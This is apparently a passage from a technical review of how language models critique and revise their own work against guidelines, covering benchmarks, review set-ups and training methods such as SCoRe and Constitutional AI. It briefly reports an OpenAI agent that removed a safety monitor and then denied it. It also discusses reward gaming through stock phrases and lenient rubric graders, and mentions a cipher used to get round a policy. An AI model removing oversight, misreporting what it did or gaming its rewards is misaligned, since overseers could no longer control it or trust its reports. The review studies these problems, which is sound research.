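When a self-critique loop works badly, extra rounds only bring compliance closer to its limit, *r*/(*r* + *b*). Unaided scores on RefineBench hardly changed over five turns. A developer can instead change who reviews the draft or what the reviewer sees.

### Presenting the draft as someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error more readily when someone else appears to have made it. Each test item was a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui put the same wrong answer in the user's message in one version and at the start of the model's own reply in the other, where the model then continued from it. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

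The items came from three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that models had really made. These are the average shares of errors that 14 models corrected, all of them running without a reasoning mode:

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
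| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of a model's correction rate for errors in its own reply to its rate for errors in the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the arithmetic errors in the user's message and 1.9% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative gap between the two rates, so it doesn't mean that models fail to correct 64.5% of their errors.

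Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which contain polished answers and almost no corrections. In several common collections, the median example had no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two collections written by reasoning models, the median example had 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 14B corrected 11.7% of errors in its own replies with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

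Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school arithmetic, the trained model corrected 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9%, and 55.6% of users' errors, down from 65.2%. Part of the gap between the two rates therefore closed because the model got worse at correcting users.

The blind spot seems to be partly caused by the text's role in the conversation. Tsui measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions of the test, then subtracted it as the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama's correction rate on school arithmetic rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity in this direction, so it must work mainly through another mechanism.

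These results are less encouraging for self-critique than they look. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the scores measure how often the model repairs wrong answers but not how often it breaks correct ones, and a model that doubted every answer would score well. The model was also not asked to review its reply, whereas a critique prompt tells it to look for faults, which may already have some of the effect of "Wait".

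The biggest problem is that someone else planted most of the errors. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these real errors, although presenting errors as a user's work does help with slips that a model could easily have caught.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar result with medical images. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about the images, each in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written the answer. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each author's errors were accepted. Since the models didn't know which answers were theirs, shared misunderstandings are a more likely explanation than deliberate defense of their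 own work, though a familiar style could also have contributed.

### Starting a new session

When a model reviews a draft in the session that produced it, the context also contains the discussion and decisions behind the draft. The reasons given there for a doubtful choice may lead the model to accept it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new session, given only the finished text, produces a better review.

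Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each text, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and omissions. The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions. Recall is the share of planted errors that the model found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two.

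| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The first version of the paper reported that the new session beat all three alternatives, but the new session came first only in the first of three runs. Song had tested only that run for statistical significance and had wrongly stated that the ranking was the same in all three runs.

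While reusing the data, Song found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of first reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The descriptions might not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded that run. The run's F1 was 19.4%, and excluding it raised the average F1 for a first review in the original session from 24.5% to 27.1%. The new session's lead over that review was then no longer significant (*p* = 0.26), and its lead over the version that included the original request was borderline (*p* = 0.057).

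Only the new session's lead over a second review in the original session remained significant (*p* = 0.004), and nearly all of that lead came from the first run. In the third run, the two were level. The script's prompt for the second review also told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which may have lowered the score if the model left out errors it had already reported. Language also complicates the comparison, because many of the new-session reviews were in English, those in the original session were in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors used Korean descriptions. A new session is probably the better place for a second review, but these data don't show that it beats a single review in the original session.

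The reviewers received no guideline, only five general questions about accuracy, consistency, suitability, possible misunderstandings and completeness. A compliance reviewer also needs the rules, and sometimes the conversation. Kang and colleagues' airline agent did better when a separate call to the same model reviewed its actions against the policy. When they hid the conversation from the reviewer, the agent failed every task that required action. A new session should therefore leave out the model's reasons for its draft but keep the evidence needed to apply the rules. This differs from deleting the dialogue before a revision, which rarely fixed the stuck runs in the Shenzhen team's tests.

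### Reviewing again

People who review documents often ask the author questions and then look again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tried this with the same 30 texts and the same model, using a new session for every step. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and another session reviewed the text again. Two other versions gave the second reviewer only the questions, or nothing from the first round. The scores pool the findings of both rounds:

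| Reviews | Recall | False alarms per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 52.9% | 5.2 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions | 59.1% | 9.2 | 29.3% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Independent second review | 62.0% | 9.7 | 26.3% |

The scores for a single review are higher than in the first paper because Song improved the matching program's handling of Korean.

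With questions and answers, the second round increased false alarms by 62%. It added about nine false alarms for each new planted error it found, and it found no new planted errors in half of the texts. Song suggests that a reviewer who has to find something new will start to report speculative problems once the obvious errors are gone. In a pilot, the reviewer also shifted its attention from the text to the conversation. In one case, three of its four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers. Telling it to treat the answers as background reduced false alarms only slightly.

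More reviews did raise recall, so Song's conclusion that the best number of reviews is one is too strong. Whether the extra recall is worth the false alarms depends on how the findings are used. A person checking a contract might accept nine false alarms to catch one more serious error, but if an automatic loop revises the text after every finding, each false alarm is another chance to damage it.

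The scoring also makes the second round look worse than it was. When a review reported the same planted error twice, the repeat counted against precision, although a simple program could merge repeats. With repeats removed, the average counts imply a precision of about 34% for one review and 26% for the version with questions and answers, compared with the published 30% and 20%.

It may be better to run extra reviews separately and keep only findings that at least two out of three agree on. This gave the highest F1 in the study, 39.3%, but that was only 1.7 points above a single review, and Song tested the vote only against the two-round version.

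### Asking a different model

A different model may not share the misunderstanding that caused an error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reviewed, and compared their reviews with Claude's.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Opus in a new session, and the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, scored between 24% and 27%. The clearer gain came from combining two reviews. These counts are from reviewers who saw only the text:

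| Two reviews | Texts | Planted errors found by either |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and Opus | 30 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 29 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 29 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Following an Opus review with a GPT-5.4 review found significantly more errors than following it with a second Opus review. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Opus reviews together. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped mainly because it was good at this task. The two models did find partly different errors, with 35 in common out of the 56 Opus found and the 64 GPT-5.4 found. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 points.

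The size of the gain also depends on which runs are paired. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song repeated the comparison on existing data from another benchmark, ReaLMistake, and found no detectable advantage for a mixed pair. The main experiment may still understate how much a second model helps with real drafts, because planted errors don't come from the author's own misunderstandings.

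A second model adds its own false alarms. The cross-model reviews averaged about 3.8 per text, compared with 3.1 for Opus in a new session, so a developer who used both would have about seven per text to sort through if few overlapped. A keyword search suggested that 9.4% of the cross-model false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist. Some of the others may be real faults that nobody planted, since the program counted every unmatched finding as false.

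Song also varied whether the outside reviewers saw the original request. Leaving it out hardly changed GPT-5.4's score and raised the two Gemini scores by 2 to 3 points, although Song didn't test these changes for significance. A reader could spot most of the planted errors without knowing the request. A compliance reviewer still needs the guideline, because nobody could check a ban on the word "guarantee" without knowing about the ban.

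A weak model is little use for reviewing a stronger model's work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find wrong steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three models compared in detail, marked almost every step as correct and couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. This may be self-bias, but those errors may also have been harder to find, since GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's solutions too.

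### Making one reviewer responsible for the whole

When several agents build something together, each can approve its own part while none of them checks the whole. Suppose the kettle notice has a limit of 30 words, three agents write ten words each, and a fourth adds the closing phrase. Every sentence may look fine, but the notice is too long.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious version of this problem with five Claude models. In one task, a manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average, but they couldn't do both. Treating one patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost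 at least $1,445 per patient.

A single agent usually favoured catching cases more than a team did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, so using a more capable model didn't reliably make a team safer.

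Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did better when one coder served as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and when the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

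| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read each run's records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification apparently made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. On the news task, the behaviours did not significantly explain any of the gains, and the lead's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

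A higher safety score does not mean better compliance with the full instructions, because catching more cases means spending more. A team that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The experiment shows which goal the agents favoured when they had to choose, and it covers only Claude models. Still, it gives a reason to let one reviewer check the finished answer against the whole guideline and change any part of it.

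### Criticising the critique

"Recursive" can also mean critiquing a critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer can be easier than producing it. If so, people might supervise work too hard for them to check directly.

Their procedure starts with two answers to the same question. A first-order critic reads both, explains which reasoning is sound and gives its own answer. A second-order critic reads the two answers and two first-order critiques, then gives its own answer. A third-order critic reads all of this plus two second-order critiques. With the kettle notice, one first-order critic might report 34 words and another might approve the length. The second-order critic would then only have to count the words to settle the disagreement.

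Each level of critique takes more work, so Wen and colleagues compare it with a majority vote that uses the same amount. For a second-order critique, which requires two answers, two critiques and the second-order critique itself, they use a vote among five separate answers. They also compare it with a "naive" vote, which only counts the verdicts the critic has already read, to check whether the critic's own analysis adds anything.

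They first tested people on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees.

| Questions | One answer | One critique | Second-order critique | Vote, equal effort: answers | Vote, equal effort: critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
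| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Second-order critique beat the naive vote on all five sets, by 3 to 9 points, so the participants were contributing something beyond the vote. But its lead over a vote among first-order critiques was only 0 to 4 points. One question equals 1.6 points, so the largest lead is fewer than three questions. Most of the improvement over a single critique could have come from asking more people. A third level, tested on two sets, raised English reading to 67.2% and mathematics to 93.8%, and beat votes of equal effort by about 3 to 4 points.

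People also reviewed answers and critiques by two Qwen2.5 models, on questions where the models usually did better than the participants. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the participants were more accurate than the AI output they had just read. On hard mathematics, for example, they answered 43.8% correctly alone and 68.8% after reading answers by the larger model, which was right 63.3% of the time. The third level was worse than the second in three of the four settings.

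When models did every step themselves, higher-order critiques mostly failed to beat the first answer. Accuracy did improve on selected questions that the models usually got wrong. On such questions from a mathematics set, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% with one answer to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three levels of critique. The later levels added little, and the selection excluded most of the questions where a critique could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

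Wen and colleagues also sorted the results by what the critic had read:

| Input to Qwen2.5 14B | First-order critic correct | Second-order critic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| Two wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The critic nearly always agreed with its two inputs when both were right or both were wrong. When one was right and the other wrong, it chose the right answer only slightly more than half the time. If two critiques of a kettle notice both approve "guaranteed" because they misread the ban in the same way, a third critique by this model would be very unlikely to flag the word.

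## Can training make self-critique work?

A second reviewer leaves the first model unchanged, so the model repeats the same errors in its next draft. Developers can instead train the model on answers revised through a self-critique loop, so that its first drafts comply more often. They can also use training to teach it the guideline, so that it can recall the rules while it reasons, or to reward critiques that find real faults and revisions that fix them.

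A model trained on revised answers may write better drafts and still be bad at finding its own violations, so a study has to measure the model's repair and break rates to show that it has learned to review.

### Learning from revised answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They wrote 16 principles for it, which they called a constitution. The supervised stage of their method has five steps:

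1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
2. A program draws one of the 16 principles at random, and the model criticises its answer under that principle. In the example, the critique is that breaking into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its answer to remove the harm. The new reply advises the user against the idea.
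4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with a newly drawn principle each time, for four revisions in total.
5. A model with no assistant training learns from the original prompts and the revised answers. This is fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples.

The fine-tuning examples leave out the principles and the critiques. The new model therefore learns to write in one step what the loop produced in several, but it doesn't learn to criticise itself.

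The loop revised its answers to 182,831 prompts four times each, producing about 731,000 revised answers. Bai and colleagues added about 271,000 ordinary helpful answers to stop the model from becoming harmless but useless.

They scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while a separate helpfulness score fell. In the samples they read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that these scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions lie. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score, though they expected it to make the answers more varied.

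Bai and colleagues compared the full critique-and-revision loop with one in which the model revised its answer directly. Writing critiques first improved the harmlessness scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. A developer who only wants training data from a large model might skip the critique and make one fewer model call per round. Bai and colleagues kept it because it may show how the model reached its revision.

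Crowdworkers then found the fine-tuned model less harmful, but also less helpful, than a model trained only for helpfulness. They found it more harmful and less helpful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kamoi and colleagues object that the first prompt never mentioned avoiding harm. That is a good reason not to treat the results as evidence of self-correction, but it matters less for training, where the aim is to produce good examples by any means.

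*Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025) applies a similar idea to rules about format, length, number of items and required content. The framework, Re5, runs on openly available models, though a stronger model first extracts the task and the rules from each request. The model drafts an answer and checks it for structural faults such as repeated phrases. It then checks each type of rule with a separate prompt and edits only the parts that need changing, because Park found that full rewrites often lost what the earlier answer got right. An outside program counts characters for the length rules, and the model makes all the other checks itself, including small counts such as the number of keywords.

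Park ran Re5 on 30,000 requests and kept the 11,686 cases (39%) in which the final answer scored higher than the first. Park then trained a model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better answer in a pair. According to Park, the trained model followed instructions about as well as models trained on all 30,000 requests with answers from GPT-4o mini. A model judge preferred the revised answers to the first ones 64.24% of the time. This matters because revising for compliance can make an answer worse in other ways. Park notes that answers from DeCRIM, the loop that Ferraz and colleagues built, had a low win rate for overall quality.

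But Re5 chose its training data mostly by its own scores. Keeping only answers whose scores rose will favour those the critic overrates, as in the translation experiments by Xu and colleagues. Only the length rules are protected from this, because a character counter checks them.

### Learning to recall the guideline

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of a guideline. OpenAI used this method to train its o-series models, which reason before they answer. It first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant part of the safety policy into the model's prompt and had the model reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also see the policy, scored the results, and OpenAI discarded the poor ones.

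The researchers then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. The reasoning in these examples still referred to the policy, so the model had to learn the policy's content to reproduce that reasoning. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model rewarded answers that followed the policy. People wrote the policy but didn't write or label any of the answers.

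In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for a payment method the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model, o1, decodes the request in its reasoning, works out that the cipher is an attempt to get around the policy, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. Align3 also brings rules into the reasoning, but it inserts their text each time, whereas o1 recalls them from training.

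OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy, because o1 also reasoned differently from the others. *STAIR* (2025) points out that deliberative alignment depends on starting with a strong reasoning model. It describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open reasoning models, mostly with 8 billion parameters. Before the safety training, most of them couldn't resist even simple harmful requests.

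A guideline learned in training is also harder to change than one in a prompt. If a shop raises its word limit from 30 to 40, it can edit a prompt in seconds, but a model trained on the old limit may keep recalling it. Training in a guideline suits a policy that is long, stable and the same for every user.

A developer can also withdraw the guideline gradually. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, had a model write several answers to each question and showed it a different share of the rubric each time. With five answers, the shares at the start of training would be close to 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The shares shrink towards zero as training continues. The training update treats each answer as if the model had written it without seeing the rubric, which encourages the model to meet the criteria unprompted. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained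 this way performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on 500 questions from HealthBench. That benchmark also grades answers against rubrics, so the test closely resembles the training.

### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Knowing the text of a rule doesn't tell a model what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's public guideline for its models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The stated aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The update also removes most of the detailed style rules.

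OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help its models learn these values and will share results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This work is not yet evidence that teaching values improves compliance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

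The kettle notice shows the case for teaching reasons. Suppose the shop explains that it bans "guarantee" because it can't be sure of delivery dates. A model that understands this should also avoid "you will definitely have it by Friday", which a list of banned words would miss. But the same model might decide that "we cannot guarantee a date" is harmless and use the word anyway, so a reason can weaken a rule as well as extend it. The new Model Spec addresses this tension by warning against both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

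Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions but criticises many of the new examples because their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. They are also poor tests, because a model that has misunderstood one of the considerations will still pass.

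### Why examples of good corrections aren't enough

The obvious way to teach self-correction is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answered each problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again.

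They built two kinds of training set from the model's own answers. One, following a method called STaR, kept only the attempts in which a wrong answer became right. The other paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The repair and break rates below follow from the published results on 500 test problems:

| Training | First answer correct | After review | Repair rate | Break rate |
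|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After training on successful corrections, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Every training example began with a wrong answer, so the model had no chance to learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right reduced the damage but also discouraged useful changes. In the fifth row, no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

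Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is distribution shift, meaning the errors in the training set differ from those the model makes later. As training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. Similarly, in a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro could fix 59.8% of another model's faulty programs after training on pairs, up from 47.3%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

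The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model writes the best first answer it can and then barely changes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers didn't prevent this. On the training problems, a model can get as much reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it as by learning to correct mistakes, and repeating is easier to learn.

### Rewarding the improvement

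SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, trains the model on mistakes it is making at the time and discourages collapse in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to improve on its usual first answers. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

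*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which uses SCoRe as a baseline for a newer method, sets α to 10. The rewards are then:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer | Both rewards together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
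| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 | −9 |

The large penalty in the last row teaches the model not to spoil a right answer. But the table also shows a possible loophole: a model could earn more by writing a wrong answer and fixing it than by being right twice. The results show no sign of this, since 60.0% of first answers were correct after training both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised accuracy after review from 62.6% to 64.4%.

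Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 points from SCoRe on mathematics. Most of that figure comes from the original model, whose accuracy fell by 11.2 points after it reviewed its work, while the trained model's rose by 4.4. On the 500 test problems, the trained model repaired 29 answers and broke 7. It improved more on a set of programming problems, where its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% after review.

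Ordinary training for a single answer, the best one-call alternative, reached 61.8% on the mathematics problems, 2.6 points below the second answer. Kumar and colleagues also compared two ways of voting with SCoRe, using 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 fresh answers improved accuracy by 7.4%, while voting among 16 answers, each revised once, improved it by 10.5%. Mirzaei found the opposite for small models without this training, which suggests that a model has to learn to revise before revision is a good use of computation.

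If SCoRe's rates stayed constant, repeated review would move accuracy towards 86%. That is doubtful, because Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision and warn that later rounds may be less effective. They also tested only mathematics and programming. A word counter could supply *r*₁ and *r*₂ in the same way for a guideline about length, but no such program exists for a rule about tone.

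### Training a critic for a particular writer

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) studies creative writing and research reports, for which no program can decide whether an answer is good. One model, the actor, writes a text and revises it after another model, the critic, gives feedback.

They first tested whether a better critic leads to better revisions. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised a model judge's ratings of the critiques but hardly improved the revisions. Using a larger actor with the same critiques improved the revisions substantially. This fits the Shenzhen team's experiments, in which some models couldn't act on a perfect report.

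A critique can therefore be correct but useless to the actor that receives it. A strong actor may also improve a text for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim and colleagues designed a reward to account for both. A model judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the actor followed it, whether the targeted part of the text improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the instruction. It then gives the critique a single score from 1 to 10.

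For each draft, the critic writes several critiques, and the same actor revises the draft under each one. Training compares each critique's score with the average for that draft. Suppose four critiques of the kettle notice score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the first, which might name a sentence to cut, and less likely to write critiques like the last, which might only ask for a shorter notice. Since the draft and the actor are the same each time, an easy draft or a capable actor can't make one critique score higher than another.

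The actor then trains with DPO on revisions that improved on their drafts. Its faults change as it improves, so training alternates between the critic and the actor. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way produced better results than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. It also beat critics trained on only the quality of the critique or only the quality of the final text. With both models training in turn, the WritingBench score of the actor, Qwen3-8B, rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

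These gains are in general quality, so they don't measure how often the critic would catch a 31-word notice. The reward also depends on the judge, so if the judge misreads the instruction, a critique based on the same misreading can receive the full reward.

### What a biased critic teaches

Suppose a shop wants to train a model on notices the model itself drafted. The shop's ban on "guarantee" also covers "guaranteed", but the model applies it only to the exact word. Of 1,000 drafts, 700 comply, 150 contain "guarantee" through carelessness, and 150 contain "guaranteed" because of the misreading. The same model acts as critic and approves 95% of the compliant drafts, 20% of the careless ones, and all of the ones containing "guaranteed".

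It therefore approves 665 + 30 + 150 = 845 drafts, of which 78.7% comply. The filter has raised compliance, but it has also raised the share of notices with "guaranteed" from 15% to 17.8%. If the next version of the model reproduces the mix in its training data and then filters its own drafts in the same way, the shares change as follows:

| Training data | Compliant | "Guarantee" | "Guaranteed" | Drafts the critic approved |
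|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered drafts | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | – |
| After one filter | 78.7% | 3.6% | 17.8% | 84.5% |
| After two | 80.2% | 0.8% | 19.0% | 93.2% |
| After three | 79.9% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 95.4% |
| After ten | 73.6% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 96.3% |

The careless errors soon disappear. After that, compliance falls, because the critic still rejects 5% of the compliant notices and none of the notices that contain "guaranteed". The critic's approval rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the training was still working.

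This example is simplified. A real model doesn't reproduce its training data exactly, and new prompts and ordinary human data may dilute the error. But the example shows why one successful round of self-training doesn't justify running ten.

Training can also go wrong even when the filter is accurate. In the experiment that trained on successful corrections, an answer key confirmed every correction, so the training set contained no wrong final answers. The break rate still rose from 30.0% to 35.4%, because the filter had removed every case in which the right decision was to change nothing.

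Similar damage can occur without any change to the model's weights. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, rules and stored notes after each batch of tasks. Without outside grading, agents using earlier methods often got worse over time. On four streams of changing tasks, their results rose and fell as new edits overwrote old skills, and sometimes dropped below those of the unedited agent. In some cases, a broad rule written to fix a recent failure made the agent fail tasks it had been doing correctly.

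### Complying in wording only

Training can also teach a model to satisfy a critic with particular phrases, as happened in the second stage of Constitutional AI. In that stage, a model compared pairs of answers under a randomly drawn principle. Its choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was significantly less harmful than the one from the supervised stage.

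With too much training, however, the model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly rejected the idea but then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were, which had little to do with the question. Some other replies were too harsh. Bai and colleagues give examples of these faults but don't say how often they occurred.

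Bai and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and they limited how much a single high-confidence judgment could influence the reward model. When the judging model reasoned before choosing between two answers, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues restricted these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which led to less extreme replies.

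Rubrics allow the same kind of imitation. In the method from Zhou, Li and colleagues, a grading model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total positive points. For a request to introduce reinforcement learning, one of their rubrics gives 3 points for a logical step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward, and deducts 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. An answer that meets both positive criteria earns 9 out of 9, or 2 out of 9 if it also confuses the two terms.

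A lenient grader might give the 6 points to an answer that only lists the three terms. Such an answer would also avoid the deduction for confusing the terms, because it never explains them. Training would then favour lists of terms over explanations. The deduction helps only if the grader looks for understanding. A developer could test the grader with answers that contain the right words but explain nothing.

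### Anchoring the training signal

The usual reply to these worries is that the model doesn't have to be the only judge of its training data. A checker, another model or a person can provide part of the training signal, and several of these experiments got better results with outside help.

SCoRe uses a reliable answer key to reward the model during training, and the model learns to review its work without the key. The training on successful corrections used the same kind of key but failed, so an accurate signal isn't enough. The reward also has to cover the cases in which the model should leave its answer alone.

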